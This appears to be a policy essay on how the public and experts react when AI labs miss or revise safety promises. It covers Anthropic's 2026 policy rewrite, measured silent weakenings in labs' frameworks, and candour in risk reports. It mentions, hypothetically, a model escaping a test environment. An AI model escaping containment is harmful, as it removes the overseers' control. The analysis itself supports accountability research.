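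The researchers found no significant difference between reactions to the news about lobbying and the news about missed goals. Everyone in the experiment had just seen charts of steady progress, so to them a report of no progress meant that the company's own figures were misleading. The result may not mean that people treat an honest shortfall like bad faith, which would be discouraging for a lab that wants to be candid. A lab that misses a goal and publishes the miss, as Anthropic did with its Constitution goal, is in a different position.

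The first of the six experiments is more encouraging about candour. In it, 338 students compared two companies with bad results. One had published a glowing report that a news organisation contradicted, and the other had published the bad results itself. On average the students preferred the company that disclosed its own bad results, scoring 5 on a scale where 4 meant no preference, and many gave honesty as their reason. However, both companies' bad results became public. The experiment didn't include a company that kept quiet and was never found out, though labs are tempted to keep quiet when the chance of discovery is low.

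Jung, Bhaduri and Ha-Brookshire (2020), in *What to say and what to do*, found that consumers thought a company less hypocritical when they saw clear sustainability goals, which seems to contradict the idea of a penalty. They gave each of 548 American consumers one of six descriptions of a company. The company either did or didn't state sustainability goals in its mission, and its sustainability work was perfect, imperfect or absent.

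This is an average over all three levels of performance, so it can hide a penalty for failure. Suppose stating a goal lowers perceived hypocrisy by 1 point for companies that meet the goal and by 0.5 points for those that partly meet it, but raises perceived hypocrisy by 0.6 points for those that do nothing. On average, perceived hypocrisy would still fall by 0.3 points. Jung and colleagues also found less perceived hypocrisy when a company's activities matched its mission, which is consistent with a hidden penalty. The average result still matters to a lab deciding whether to promise, because the lab will keep some of its promises and can expect credit for those.

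### When a good record protects

Godfrey (2005), a management scholar, argued that good works act as a kind of insurance, because a company that has helped society earns goodwill, which makes people less likely to assume it meant harm or was reckless when something goes wrong. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) tested the idea by studying how the stock market reacted to legal and regulatory actions against companies. Activities that benefited society at large protected a company's value, but those aimed at its trading partners did not.

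*Corporate Social (Ir) responsibility and Corporate Hypocrisy* (Chen, Hang and colleagues, 2020) used four experiments to examine why this might happen. In one, 190 British adults read about an invented retailer that had opened a store on wetlands, where the bird population then fell by 55%. Participants who knew nothing of the retailer's past rated its hypocrisy at 4.13 out of 7. The rating was 3.76 among those who had first read that it led its industry in tackling rural youth unemployment and gave £2 million a year whatever its profits. It was 4.50 among those who had first read that it gave far less than its rivals and gave nothing in some unprofitable years.

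In another of the experiments, with 325 people, a strong record again helped (3.75, against 4.50 with no record) and a weak one made almost no difference (4.42). Chen and colleagues found that a strong record made the retailer seem warm, meaning kind and generous, which led people to think its motives were sincere. Its perceived competence didn't have this effect.

The retailer had earned its protection through expensive actions, and nobody tested a company that had only announced good intentions. Switching on costly safeguards, or delaying a product as OpenAI did with Astra, might count as such an action. A promise that lapses when rivals catch up is more like a charity budget that a company drops in a bad year.

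A good record also seems to protect a company better against some failures than others. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, it reduced perceived hypocrisy more when the misconduct concerned a different issue. The Institute for Public Relations, summarising research by Yue and colleagues, reports that people rated a company's hypocrisy at roughly 5.5 out of 7 when it misbehaved in the same area as its earlier good works, and at 4 when it misbehaved in another. When the misconduct was in the same area, the company's level of commitment made no difference (5.22 for high commitment and 5.23 for low).

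Investors may draw the same distinction. Chen and colleagues cite Janney and Gove (2011), who found that investors punished companies more harshly for misconduct in areas where the companies had a record of responsibility. Rhee and Haunschild (2006) found that after recalls in the American car industry, carmakers with good reputations suffered a larger market penalty than those with poor ones. This need not contradict Godfrey, because a carmaker known for quality has made an implicit claim about its cars, and a recall is evidence against that claim.

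Goodwill is likely to protect an AI lab least after a safety failure, the kind that matters most, because the lab has made promises about safety. A lab might earn goodwill by giving free software to schools, but if one of its models escapes from a test environment, critics will compare the escape with what the lab said about containment.

Some companies seem to expect this kind of judgement. Carlos and Lewis (2018) studied firms that kept quiet about their membership of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a prominent environmental distinction. The threat of looking hypocritical was greater for firms with stronger environmental reputations. These firms had a reason not to publicize their membership, because doing so would have made their next environmental accident look worse.

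### Hedged promises and early admissions

If a false signal causes the anger, speakers who don't send one should avoid that anger. Jordan and colleagues tested this with "honest" hypocrites, who condemn an act but admit that they sometimes commit it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and condemned nobody. Admitting to an unrelated but equally serious offence didn't help, so the admission had to correct the false impression, not simply show frankness.

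Hedging can also lead people to judge a speaker more harshly. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* (Huppert, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports six studies with 3,545 participants that compared people who said it is never okay to lie with people who said it is sometimes okay. When both then told equivalent lies, participants judged those who had hedged to be less moral, by 0.34 to 0.71 standard deviations in the first five studies. Few participants believed that lying is never okay, but they still took the absolute statement as a sign that the speaker would be more honest in future, even after the speaker had broken it. Participants also judged people who hedged more harshly than people who took no position.

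These findings are compatible because the honest hypocrite admits to doing something they call wrong, while the hedger says the act is sometimes fine. A lab can write either kind of caveat. It can say that nobody should release a certain model without a certain safeguard, but admit that it may not finish the safeguard in time. Or it can use an escape clause to say that releasing the model without the safeguard is acceptable if a rival has already done so. Anthropic's Roadmap is closer to the first kind, because in it the company stated how confident it was of meeting some of its goals.

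The work on hedging may also help explain why Anthropic's old policy sounded firmer in conversation than its footnote allowed. A firm commitment wins more trust than a qualified one, and Huppert and colleagues found that people who make public statements, including US government officials, expect to be penalized for leaving themselves flexibility. That doesn't mean anyone at Anthropic reasoned this way. Lying is also an unusual subject to hedge about, because someone who says that lying is sometimes fine gives listeners a reason to doubt everything else they say. A lab that reserves the right to respond to competitors hasn't given them that reason.

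The honest hypocrites admitted to the behavior at the same time as they condemned it, before anyone had formed a false impression of them. Their example therefore also doesn't show that a lab can repair the damage by confessing after a failure.

### From survey panels to the people who judge labs

None of these experiments involved an AI company. Most participants were students, online consumers or voters, who usually had only a short text to judge from and didn't always read it carefully. Chen and colleagues excluded about a third of their 1,796 recruits for failing basic checks, such as naming the company they had just read about. Such readers may be a fair model of a public that learns about AI from headlines, but they are a poor model of Williams and Freund or Mowshowitz, who read policies line by line and know what the footnotes permit.

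The experiments are also less realistic because participants learn of the promise and the failure within minutes of each other. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 20 months after it signed the White House commitments, and few of its users were probably thinking about those commitments until Fortune and others brought them up. How harshly people judge a real lab depends partly on whether journalists, campaigners and rivals keep track of its old promises.

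Survey respondents can say they would shop elsewhere without having to do it. A business that has built its products on one lab's model would have to test and perhaps rewrite them before switching, so surveys of buying intentions probably overestimate how many customers would leave. Employees may react more strongly, since some joined partly because of the promises and have other offers. Chen and colleagues cite Scheidler and colleagues (2019), who linked employees' perceptions of corporate hypocrisy to emotional exhaustion and higher staff turnover. The hypocrisy in that study was inconsistent treatment of staff and outsiders, which differs considerably from a missed safety goal.

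Share prices are better evidence of investors' reactions than questionnaires. But Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when it dropped its pause commitment, and the effect of a missing safety report for one Gemini model would be hard to detect in the share price of a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. Investors also have a financial interest in the policy, so some may welcome the end of a promise that would have delayed revenue. Regulators differ even more from survey respondents, because they have to apply the wording of a rule and give reasons.

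If the findings carry over even roughly, the same safety lapse should damage Anthropic's reputation more than xAI's. Anthropic is better regarded for safety, which is also where it has claimed the most credit. xAI, which failed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment, has less of a reputation to lose. Judgement of Anthropic would probably be harshest if an outsider exposed a failure that the company had denied in one of its own reports, and milder if it had warned that it might miss the goal. This is a reason for a lab to be careful about promising what it may not deliver, but not a reason to avoid becoming known for safety, since Anthropic's reputation could fall further than xAI's and still be the better of the two.

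An experiment on AI companies would be cheap to run. Researchers could describe a model released without a safety report and tell only some participants that the company had promised to publish one. A third group could read a promise with an escape clause, and a fourth could learn that the company had admitted the lapse before anyone else noticed. The participants should include software buyers and AI engineers as well as the public, and should have something at stake, such as a real choice between two paid chatbots.

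## How revisions of safety frameworks were disclosed and received

AI labs' revisions of their safety frameworks show how people react to real changes in real promises, but they are less controlled than an experiment because labs choose whether to explain themselves. A lab that loosens a promise can explain the change, mention it vaguely or say nothing. If critics are hardest on the labs that explain, other labs will learn to keep quiet. The most prominent case so far is Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company announced and defended at length and which drew wide criticism.

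### What the old policy implied about pausing

In the first version of the policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay releasing new ones whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. It dropped that sentence in the policy's first major revision, in October 2024.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, had a more gradual procedure. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would start with temporary measures. If those weren't enough, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the danger was theft, delete the weights. Until ASL-3 security was in place, it would also stop training any model at least as capable as one that needed it. Anthropic expected to need the stronger steps only rarely.

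This explicit rule about training covered only ASL-3, which Anthropic put in place in May 2025. For more dangerous models, readers had to infer a pause from two other passages. Anthropic called the whole policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It also promised to specify the safeguards for each capability threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. A reader of both would reasonably conclude that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build the safeguards.

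Meanwhile the escape clause had become much wider. Williams and Freund trace it back to 2023, when Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help with the defence. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

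A careless competitor was always likely, more so than an extreme emergency. In version 2.2 the clause was in footnote 17, attached to a paragraph about who approves changes to the policy, where few people would look for the limits of the company's main promise.

### What Anthropic removed, kept and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is largest for AI that could dramatically speed up research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that nobody, including a state-backed team, could use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. The company itself plans security research, better logging of its own AI development and regular tests of its models' behaviour, but it says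 it can't guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

Williams and Freund point out that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict requirements for future models and could relax them if rivals were careless. It now begins with looser requirements and will tighten them if rivals are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

Anthropic removed the description of its safety framework as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also removed the rules on pausing training and deleting weights, and its promise to make a written case, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

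Anthropic kept the ASL-3 protections and promised to maintain or improve them. Staff can still report violations anonymously, and an outside party still checks about once a year whether the company has followed its procedures. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguard already in use. It did weaken its commitment to adopting stronger ones in the future.

The main additions were the Roadmap and the Risk Reports. The reports must also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, if those models pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, its board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions.

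An appendix also keeps a much narrower promise to pause. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Both conditions are hard to establish because labs know little about one another's unreleased models, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether they apply.

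### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic named three obstacles to keeping the old policy. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the higher requirements looked impossible for one company to meet. RAND, a research institute, had described the level of security needed to defend against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

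Anthropic justified the change by pointing to competition. It argued that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic said this situation hadn't yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for, so it changed the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

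Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a somewhat different account. He didn't think current models posed a high risk of catastrophe, and he said the poor prospects for regulation were not new. He saw the revision mainly as a way to correct design flaws, including the pressure the old policy put on the company's risk assessments.

Some of this is ordinary iteration, by the distinction drawn earlier. Anthropic had learned that its thresholds were ambiguous and that a fixed list of controls was too rigid for models it hadn't yet built. The argument about competitors doesn't count as iteration.

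Karnofsky also says he began pushing for the change in February 2025. Three months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Companies are entitled to discuss changes privately, and Mowshowitz was told that the board approved this one only "very recently". But for about a year, outsiders relied on a commitment that Karnofsky, who later edited the policy, was trying to replace.

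### How people reacted

TIME reported that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy", and The Wall Street Journal wrote in its headline that the company "Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old policy as a "binary trigger" that stopped training at a threshold unless the company could be certain the AI would be safe. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West similarly described the old policy as a promise to stop building systems that Anthropic couldn't control.

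Journalists' summaries of the promise were firmer than the text of version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which allowed for temporary measures and careless rivals. Much of the public therefore judged the revision against a stricter promise than the one Anthropic had written. The journalists' description was reasonable, given how Anthropic's own staff had talked about the promise.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He denied that the company was making a U-turn. Futurism quoted his remark about training in an article suggesting that Anthropic might be following its rivals away from their founding ideals.

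Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports and safety roadmaps. But he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A threshold that halts development would set off that alarm, at least if the lab could tell when it had crossed the threshold.

Williams and Freund began with a "rather negative" view of the revision and became more positive as they studied the details, because they preferred an open change to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep and valued the new reports. They still thought the company could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They also argued that if Anthropic really believed only collective action would work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

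They say they were less worried than others partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. This fits the cheap-talk argument, since the people who felt cheated were those who had believed the promise.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return. In April 2026, Meta replaced its rule against releasing models with "high" risk with one that allows their release if there are sufficient safeguards. That same month, Google DeepMind published a revision that strengthened more commitments than it weakened. Only Meta's revision fits their fear, and Meta may have planned it well before February.

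### The change or the assurances

Karnofsky wanted critics to judge the new policy on its merits, and was frustrated that many treated any loosening as "inherently dishonorable". He had always thought of the original policy as a first attempt. He says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design at the start if he had known how people would react to later changes.

However, many of the specialists who criticised Anthropic considered the change on its merits and thought it was right. Anthropic employees had repeatedly assured Habryka, the LessWrong administrator, that the policy was binding. He called the policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it. He approved of abandoning it but still thought the company should be accountable for breaking a promise. Mowshowitz reports that essentially nobody argued for keeping the commitment purely because Anthropic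 had made it.

These critics were angry that Anthropic had accepted people's trust on the basis of commitments it might not honor. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that the company shouldn't have made promises it foreseeably couldn't keep. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, says Anthropic employees reassured him in 2022 that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, he says, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead, and he saw a pattern when Anthropic dropped that assurance too.

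Anthropic's October 2024 revision supports the critics. It dropped the 2023 sentence in which Anthropic committed to pause, which Hubinger quoted when he insisted online that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Anthropic didn't mention the deletion in its changelog, where it wrote that it was "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Someone who had read the first version and then only Anthropic's summaries of later changes would have had no reason to think the promise had become less definite.

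Other people objected to the change itself. Williams and Freund thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and Painter worried about the new system. News reports also focused on what Anthropic had dropped. Most of the specialist reactions cited here come from Mowshowitz's selection, which leans towards people who had argued with Anthropic about its promises before.

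Still, the two complaints create different incentives. Punishing a lab for revising its policy gives it a reason to keep bad rules or promise very little, while a lab punished for making its policy sound firmer than it was can avoid the penalty by describing the next one accurately. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression it gave. A better explanation in February 2026 couldn't have undone that impression, because the company would have needed to correct it years earlier.

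### Counting what companies leave out

Anthropic's deletion of the 2023 sentence is a silent revision, a material change that the company didn't identify in its own account of the update. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could find of twelve developers' frameworks to measure how common these revisions are. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions, and he compared twelve pairs of successive versions.

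Zhu defined a commitment as any statement that a company will, may or does follow some practice. He and an AI system matched each commitment in the earlier version with its counterpart in the later one, then looked for new ones. This produced 710 commitment instances, and the same commitment can appear in more than one pair of versions. Each had stayed the same, become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or been added.

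Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, who had to act, what triggered it, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what followed from a result. Rewording that left its force unchanged didn't count. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

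Meta announced the change to its rule on high-risk models, writing in its change log that the measure had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so every twelve. Zhu classed this change as partially announced because Microsoft said it was "adjusting the update cadence" but not that the discussions would be less frequent. OpenAI silently weakened a commitment to enable outside research and government access to its models, and did not mention this in its change log.

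Zhu calculates two rates:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic's February 2026 revision made 86 material changes, of which 28 were announced, 31 partially announced and 27 unannounced. The strict rate, which counts both partially announced and unannounced changes, was 67% (58 of 86). The lenient rate, which counts only unannounced changes, was 31% (27 of 86). Across the eight revisions for which companies published some account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate 30%.

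By Zhu's count, Anthropic's explanation of this revision ran to more than 14,000 words. It covered why Anthropic no longer promised to pause, but didn't mention that the company had also stopped promising to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only entry on the old list was the ability to carry out sophisticated cyber attacks, the same kind of danger that led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra six months later.

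Anthropic had also promised in version 2.2 to record any differences from the previous text in a change log. For version 3.0, it wrote there only that the update was a comprehensive rewrite and linked to the announcement. This was arguably a small breach of that promise, although Anthropic explained the larger change very openly. The company had published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, for version 2.2, and has done so for each of the four versions since 3.0. Zhu traced one of these redlines in full and found that it marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, Anthropic's written summaries alone would have left two of them undisclosed. A redline of a complete rewrite would have been much harder to use, since nearly every line would be marked.

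### Are companies quieter about weakening?

Zhu found that 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. These changes affected 230 of the 536 commitment instances in the twelve earlier versions, or 43%. About as many didn't materially change. The 75% excludes 173 new commitments. With these included, just under half of all material changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment. The additions don't cancel out the losses, though, because a promise to publish another report doesn't replace a promise to stop.

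On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. In Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision, all six weakenings were silent, but only two of the ten strengthenings were. In Anthropic's February revision, the rates were nearly equal, at 77% for weakenings and 75% for strengthenings, though that revision had only four strengthenings.

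On the lenient reading, the overall gap almost disappears. Companies said nothing about roughly 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. They were about as likely to mention the general area of a weakening as of a strengthening, but less likely to make clear what had changed when the change was a weakening. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A reader who knows this can at least check the changes, and would find that one threshold had lost its only number.

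None of this shows that anyone meant to hide anything. Zhu considers the possibility that people who write changelogs record the themes they had in mind and overlook the individual commitments affected. That would explain why so much goes unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. The gap looks more like a company presenting its best side, though changelog writers may just be more interested in the new measures they designed than in the old ones they replaced.

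The figures are also less exact than they look. Claude models did most of the initial coding and the later checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. Two further Claude models agreed closely with him about which changes were material. On whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, their agreement with him was about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Almost all their disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partially announced. Using Anthropic's models to help judge Anthropic's disclosures is also a possible conflict of interest, though the strict rate for the company's two revisions combined was 62%, close to the average.

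The lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Grouping the changes by section of the document, rather than counting each commitment, lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Nobody has made the same measurement for other industries, so a strict rate of 64% may be normal for documents of this kind.

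Another problem with judging Anthropic by these numbers is that every commitment counts equally, so dropping the promise to pause has the same weight as dropping a promise to maintain a list. Anthropic announced its most important change, but a company could score better by listing trivial edits and omitting the most important one.

### OpenAI, Google and xAI

The table shows some of the revisions Zhu compared. The third column gives the number of commitments in the earlier version that the company weakened, removed or moved elsewhere.

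| Revision | Company's account | Earlier commitments weakened | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Itemised | 47 of 73 (64%) | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Itemised | 30 of 41 (73%) | 57% | 24% |
| xAI, August 2025 | None | 17 of 42 (40%) | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Announcement | 17 of 33 (52%) | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Announcement | 56 of 69 (81%) | 67% | 31% |
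| Meta, April 2026 | Itemised | 11 of 49 (22%) | 67% | 42% |
| xAI, June 2026 | None | 24 of 48 (50%) | – | – |

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the December 2023 test version of its Preparedness Framework. The company listed twelve changes, including a new clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI disclosed this clause openly, whereas Anthropic had put a similar one in a footnote.

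OpenAI's list left out a different change that loosened the framework. In another footnote, the company said that smaller or modified versions of a model below the High threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. Readers who cared about the framework would have wanted to know this because retraining can change what a model can do, though the rule may be sensible for minor modifications.

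In February 2025, Google deleted a much simpler promise from its AI principles, which had listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons and certain kinds of surveillance. The list dated from 2018, when employees protested against a Pentagon contract. In a post the same day as the deletion, two senior executives wrote about global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead, but they didn't plainly say that the weapons pledge was gone. Journalists noticed at once, and human rights groups condemned the change. Google DeepMind also published a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework that day, a far more technical document that attracted much less public interest.

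xAI has revised its framework four times, counting a change to its first draft, and Zhu found no account of any of these revisions. In August 2025, besides dropping the draft's specific capability thresholds, it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. In June 2026 it dropped a numerical condition for releasing a model, which was that the model should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. The bar was low, but anyone could have checked it. The new criterion is whether xAI judges the risks acceptable.

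Zhu leaves xAI's revisions out of both rates because the company published nothing to compare them with. If xAI's 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate for all twelve pairs would rise to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Ranking companies by silent revision rate alone would therefore make one that explained nothing look better than it should.

### Whether explaining a change attracts criticism

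Candour does not appear to have helped Anthropic. It gave the fullest explanation of any of these companies and faced some of the harshest criticism, while xAI explained nothing and its revisions drew little reaction. One reader of Mowshowitz's post complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its promises more than they punished OpenAI for not taking safety seriously.

But the companies differ in other ways that would produce the same pattern. Anthropic weakened a larger share of its commitments than any other company in the table, including the promise it was best known for and had used to win people's trust. xAI had a weaker reputation for safety and fewer disappointed supporters. Even if Anthropic had said nothing, somebody would have compared the two versions, and the headlines might have been worse.

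Comparing two of Anthropic's own revisions removes some of these differences. In October 2024 the company weakened 64% of its earlier commitments and dropped the sentence about pausing without mentioning it, and the reaction was much milder than in February 2026. This fits the idea that explaining a revision attracts criticism, but doesn't prove it. Anthropic was smaller and less famous in 2024, and it kept a version of the promise, to "act promptly", which is less newsworthy than ending a promise to pause.

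Google, by contrast, said little about removing its weapons pledge and still faced an immediate outcry. The pledge was short and easy to remember, and its absence was easy to notice. OpenAI weakened or removed 73% of its framework's earlier commitments, a share close to Anthropic's, but few people outside the field could have named any of them. The reactions seem to depend at least as much on how well people knew the promise as on how openly the company changed it.

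Explaining a change can still bring criticism sooner. Reporters could quote Kaplan's remark that stopping wouldn't help anyone, while xAI gave them no comparable quotation. Anthropic also identified the most important change, so critics didn't have to find it among 86. A lab concerned only with the next week's news might reasonably prefer a vague changelog entry.

Over a longer period, leaving a revision unannounced is riskier, because the evidence is public. The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, also runs a monitor that logs unannounced edits to AI companies' policies. Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's draft with the final version and found that the thresholds were gone. A company can make such comparisons harder by withdrawing old texts. Zhu had to recover 14 of his documents from the Internet Archive. Anthropic had taken down the first three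 versions of its separate compliance framework, and he couldn't retrieve them. Anthropic still lists what it changed in each version, but readers can't check the list against the missing texts.

If a company silently weakens its safety framework and someone finds out, it will have to answer for both the change and the silence. Mowshowitz, one of Anthropic's sharper critics, thanked it for announcing in advance that it wouldn't keep its promise, and said that breaking the promise silently later would have shown less integrity. He still criticized Anthropic, but clearly less harshly than he would have if it had concealed the change.

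### Backing down for a good reason

Research on foreign policy suggests that a good explanation can reduce criticism of a reversal. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (Levendusky and Horowitz, 2012) used survey experiments to study how Americans react when a president threatens to use force and then doesn't. Respondents were less critical of a president who justified backing down with new information.

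Anthropic had spent more than two years trying to apply its thresholds, and had learned that even an expensive trial couldn't settle whether its models were dangerous enough to cross one. That was new information, but the news coverage gave more attention to the argument about competitors. That argument is weaker as a claim to have learned something new, because a lab in a race knows from the beginning that its rivals may not stop. Anthropic had even provided for that possibility in its escape clause, and Karnofsky himself said that the poor prospects for regulation were not new.

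The president in the experiment also had an advantage over Anthropic, because respondents hadn't spent two years hearing the president's staff insist that the threat was unbreakable. When a company has overstated its original promise, people have less reason to trust its explanation for dropping it, especially if the evidence for that explanation is inside the company.

Blaming a badly designed policy can damage a lab's reputation in another way. If much of the penalty for backing down comes from perceived incompetence, as Nomikos and Sambanis found, a lab that admits a design flaw may avoid the charge of bad faith but look less capable. Habryka, for example, accepted that the old policy was unworkable but faulted Anthropic for publishing it.

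Williams and Freund responded more as Levendusky and Horowitz would predict, since they viewed the revision more favorably after studying the reasons for it. But they are only two people, and they had the time and expertise to compare the old and new policies clause by clause. Most people who heard that Anthropic had dropped its pledge probably read little more than the headline.

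## Do labs report findings and incidents that count against them?

Anyone can detect a silent revision to a published safety framework by comparing versions, but outsiders learn about a bad test result or an accident inside a lab only if the lab tells them or someone else finds out. Labs published a good deal of unflattering information in 2026, some of it about failures that no outsider seems to have noticed. More often, though, someone outside the company had given it a reason to investigate or disclose the problem.

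### An estimate just below the threshold

Karnofsky felt pressure not to find that Anthropic's models could dramatically speed up AI research, because the old policy would then have required a pause. Anthropic dropped that requirement in February 2026. If lighter consequences make honesty easier, the company should have found it easier to declare such a finding after that. Its August 2026 Risk Report was an early test of this.

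By then Anthropic had promised that its Risk Reports would be "direct, candid, and informative" and would discuss whether it had crossed each threshold. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July, it can meet the threshold for automated research in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

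- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained without that help.
- It must be plausible that automation, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

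Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods three times as efficient, which together are worth a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it gave a central estimate of just under two but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

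METR read both versions and thought the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of two. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

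The public wording may have been misleading, but it wasn't clearly wrong about the threshold. Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

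So Anthropic described a close judgment as clearer than it was, in the direction that suited the company, which did not require anyone to lie. The company also had to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, so many people inside could see the difference between the two versions. Before July, it had promised to share it with all staff who had regular clearance.

Anthropic had also reworded the threshold on 8 July, about a week before the date the August report describes. It now says it would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic explained the change in its changelog, and the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on it, though a sceptic might still suspect a lab that narrows a rule just before applying it. The change probably made little difference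 in August, since Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

The word "expect" is harder for Anthropic to explain away. A company that estimates its acceleration at just under two, and thinks its models are becoming more useful for research, might reasonably expect to reach two soon. Anthropic's doubts about the estimate, or about the other two conditions, may have justified waiting. Outsiders can't tell, because they haven't seen its forecasts.

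### More access, more redactions

METR could correct the August report only because Anthropic gave it access to internal information. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic shared internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models with METR, and let it interview staff. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

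In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were far from certain, and would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR's main public evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The evaluators attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October, but called this estimate subjective.

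The published assessment leaves out most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether a conclusion depended on it, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But they still have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", a phrase Brinsa quotes.

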